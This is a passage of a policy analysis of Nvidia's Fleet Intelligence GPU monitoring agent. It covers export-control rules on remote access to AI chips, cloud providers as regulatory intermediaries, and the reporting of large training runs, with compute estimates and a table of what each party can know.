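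The agent grew out of GPUd, the health checker that Nvidia acquired with Lepton AI, according to the project page for Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026). GPUd may therefore reach far more machines as part of a compliance tool than it did through Lepton's marketplace. The page lists what the agent monitors, including power, temperature, memory, errors, network use and how busy each GPU is. It also monitors the containers that hold customers' programs. Nvidia says it collects only "machine telemetry and state data", and anyone can check the agent's code.

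None of this includes the name of the company renting the machine. The service can help enforce a rule about where chips are, but not the November rule, which is about who uses them.

Location estimates are also approximate. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. One common method times how long a machine takes to answer a server in a known place. A signal travels about 125 miles through optical fiber in a thousandth of a second, so a machine that replies within that time is at most about 60 miles away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, since busy networks also cause delays. A 20-mile error wouldn't matter for telling Malaysia from mainland China, but it could place a server in Singapore when it is across the strait in Johor.

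Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the end of November. CoreWeave alone had about five times as many running a year earlier. The new requirement should raise the number Fleet Intelligence covers, but it won't apply to American neoclouds.

If the service finds a GPU in the wrong country, Nvidia can't use it to turn the GPU off, because the agent is read-only. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia might still use the data to work out how smuggled chips got where they are. But smugglers have no reason to leave the agent running, so Nvidia would probably notice instead that a GPU it had sold to a neocloud had stopped reporting or never started.

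A missing report is useful evidence only if Nvidia knows which chips to expect. It would need a full list of what server makers had delivered, and its count for Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. With a good list, daily attestation would be much better than sending staff to look at a sample of servers. Someone would still have to visit the site to find out whether a machine that failed to report was broken, in storage or gone.

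Nvidia could in principle build chips that it can disable remotely, but it rejects the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a kill switch would give hackers a single weak point to attack and would destroy trust in American technology. Its main example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia accepts monitoring software if the user knows about it and consents, but consent means less when refusing would leave the user without GPUs.

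### At a Lepton account

Nvidia deals directly with developers only on Lepton. It can end a running job there, and its account managers presumably know which companies they are setting up with GPUs.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have published rules on who may use Lepton or when it can suspend users. Its instructions for node groups cover only technical matters. The closest thing to such rules is a set of terms for DGX Cloud from September 2025, which doesn't mention Lepton.

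Under those terms, companies on a free trial must not run production work or upload sensitive data, such as health records. Nvidia acts as an administrator of the trial and tracks "jobs, customer uploaded data, and logs" for support, security and product improvement. It may "change or terminate" access "at any time without liability", and it can also delete the customer's data at any time.

With terms like these on Lepton, Nvidia could see a customer's work and stop it at once, which is far more control than chip sales give it. But the DGX Cloud terms give it these rights only during trials. Under those terms, a paying customer who asks to leave gets up to two months to start moving to another cloud, with Nvidia's help. The details of any suspension would be in Nvidia's general cloud agreement or the customer's own contract.

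A suspended customer who had brought its own machines would lose only a convenient tool. A customer using GPUs supplied through Lepton might lose access to them entirely, or might be able to keep renting them directly from the cloud that owns them, depending on who signed the contract. There is no public record of Nvidia suspending a Lepton customer for breaking a rule, and Lepton offered so few GPUs that a ban would rarely stop a customer from finding others elsewhere.

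### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 early in 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would extend export controls to renting chips over the internet. BIS has now done much of this by regulation, but a law would still matter because a company challenging the November rule in court could quote BIS's earlier opinions that cloud computing isn't an export. In its November 30 announcement, Nvidia supported efforts in Congress to write the rule into law, so this had not yet happened.

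The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted. Nvidia's plan for Fleet Intelligence resembles the location requirement, but Nvidia can drop its own requirement, delay it or make exceptions for a good customer, which it couldn't do with a law.

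### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The idea that a regulator should work through cloud companies is older than these rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the best-known case for it. The paper argues that companies renting out AI computing power could do four jobs for a regulator: secure powerful models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending access.

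Much of the argument depends on a cloud company already knowing its customer's name and payment details, how many chips the customer is renting, and for how long. Heim and colleagues thought that this kind of information, combined with technical readings that don't reveal the customer's data, could show how much computation a job had used and whether it was training a model or running one. The regulator could then concentrate on a few large customers and leave everyone else alone.

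Their main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for reports on the largest training runs and on foreign customers of American clouds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back part of the approach for a narrower purpose by making data centers responsible for knowing who their large customers are.

Later research has looked more at the hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed overlapping ways for countries to check one another's compliance with rules on large AI projects. These included security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and whistleblower protections. The researchers warned that much of the technology didn't exist yet or needed rigorous testing, and that such systems needed safeguards against abuse. Nvidia would be essential for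 the features inside its chips, but other organizations could run the other checks.

The case for enforcing rules through cloud companies applies only partly to Nvidia. Nvidia can keep records of chips and verify a GPU's identity better than any neocloud because it made the certificates. But it usually has no record of a neocloud's customers, and cutting off the neocloud's future supplies is a clumsy way to deal with one bad customer among hundreds. The neocloud can end that customer's contract the same day without affecting the others.

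### Reporting a large training run

Suppose a regulator wants to hear about any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the 2023 order. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision commonly used in training. If the job gets 40% of that speed, it will need:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

On 30,000 H100s that takes about 96 days. It would cost roughly $184 million at $2.65 per GPU-hour, so the neocloud's managers know this customer well. The table shows what each company could tell the regulator if the neocloud rents out bare metal servers.

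| Question | Developer | Neocloud | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training the model? | Knows | Knows its own customer, who may be renting the machines on | Doesn't learn this from Fleet Intelligence |
| How many GPUs, and for how long? | Knows | Knows | Can estimate if the machines are enrolled |
| How much computation? | Knows almost exactly | Can work out an upper limit | Can estimate from activity and power readings |
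| Is it training or running a model? | Knows | Can often guess from power use and the size of the cluster | Might guess from similar readings |
| What can the model do? | Knows best | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |

The neocloud can use its upper limit to decide which customers to question. If the 30,000 GPUs ran at full speed for all 96 days, they would do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, so the neocloud can tell from its invoices that the customer may have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. It can also rule out nearly everyone else, because a customer would have to rent about 3,200 H100s for a whole year, and run them at full speed throughout, to reach that threshold. The neocloud could clear every smaller customer without examining any of their work, and ask the few larger ones to explain what they ran.

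It would miss a developer who divided the run among several clouds. If four neoclouds each hosted a quarter of the work, each might calculate a total below the threshold. Nvidia could have an advantage, because Fleet Intelligence might receive readings from all four. But without customers' names, Nvidia would see four busy clusters and have no reason to connect them. A regulator that received names from the neoclouds could easily connect them.

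Nvidia could probably help most before the run started, by telling the regulator which sites had received enough GPUs to make such a run possible. It would need accurate delivery records from server makers to do this. The regulator could then ask the operators of those sites about their customers. The developer would still have to write the report, since nobody else knows what the model is.

### Should Nvidia have this job?

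Nvidia's sales, shares and guarantees all give it reasons to be lenient with neoclouds, but it also has a reason to be strict with those that buy from its competitors. If it slowed deliveries to a neocloud that had bought AMD chips, it could call the delay a compliance check, and the neocloud would find that hard to disprove. The simplest safeguard is to have someone else decide. BIS can grant or refuse a license based on records from Nvidia, and an outside auditor can check those records.

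The agent raises fewer privacy concerns for developers than for neoclouds, as long as it collects only what Nvidia says it does. How busy a neocloud's GPUs are is a commercial secret, and the neocloud would be giving it to a company that supplies it, invests in its rivals and negotiates to rent its capacity. A neocloud with half its machines idle would not want Nvidia to know that before negotiating a price. Nvidia could reduce this risk by limiting compliance checks to the chip's identity and location and making the health readings optional. The agent can already write its readings to local files, so an operator could in principle keep some of them on its own systems.

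A company that Nvidia turns away also has few ways to challenge the decision. Nvidia publishes no grounds for refusing a sale and no appeals process. A bank can also close an account without explanation, but its customer can try another bank, while a neocloud whose customers insist on Nvidia GPUs has no other supplier. Leaving the decision to a government would be only a limited help, because US law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A published standard and a right to a written explanation would be an improvement whoever decides.

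Governments outside the United States have a different complaint. Even if Malaysia is willing to let a local neocloud serve a Chinese company, the November rule can require that neocloud to ask Washington for permission. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. American companies in the five listed countries are exempt from the extra license requirement if monthly reports are filed, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. Rudometkin supports the effort to stop smuggling but worries about "vilifying an entire region", because customers who have already passed background checks now have to go through more.

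Using this power could also weaken it. A country that fears losing its GPUs has more reason to buy from Huawei, even if the chips are worse, and Nvidia could no longer monitor a neocloud that switched. Malaysia or Singapore could avoid some of the conflict by checking their own neoclouds' customers and sharing the results with the United States. Local police and regulators can also demand documents and enter buildings, which Nvidia can't do without permission.

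Relying on one company's systems is also risky. Fleet Intelligence can't shut GPUs down, so a hacker who broke into it shouldn't be able to stop the world's training runs, but might learn where many valuable chips are. If Nvidia's delivery list is wrong, a regulator that depends on it will overlook chips missing from it, or accuse a neocloud of losing machines it never received.

Most of these problems shrink if governments put the main duties on neoclouds directly, as the November rule partly does. Neoclouds would identify their customers, keep records and stop serving those who break the law. Regulators could look for false entries by comparing these records with those of Nvidia, the server maker and the electricity company. The number of neoclouds makes this harder, but a few dozen companies supply most of the capacity, and banks and their regulators manage customer checks across far more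 companies than that. Governments would most need Nvidia's sales records for the remaining small providers, which Nvidia has had the least reason to watch.
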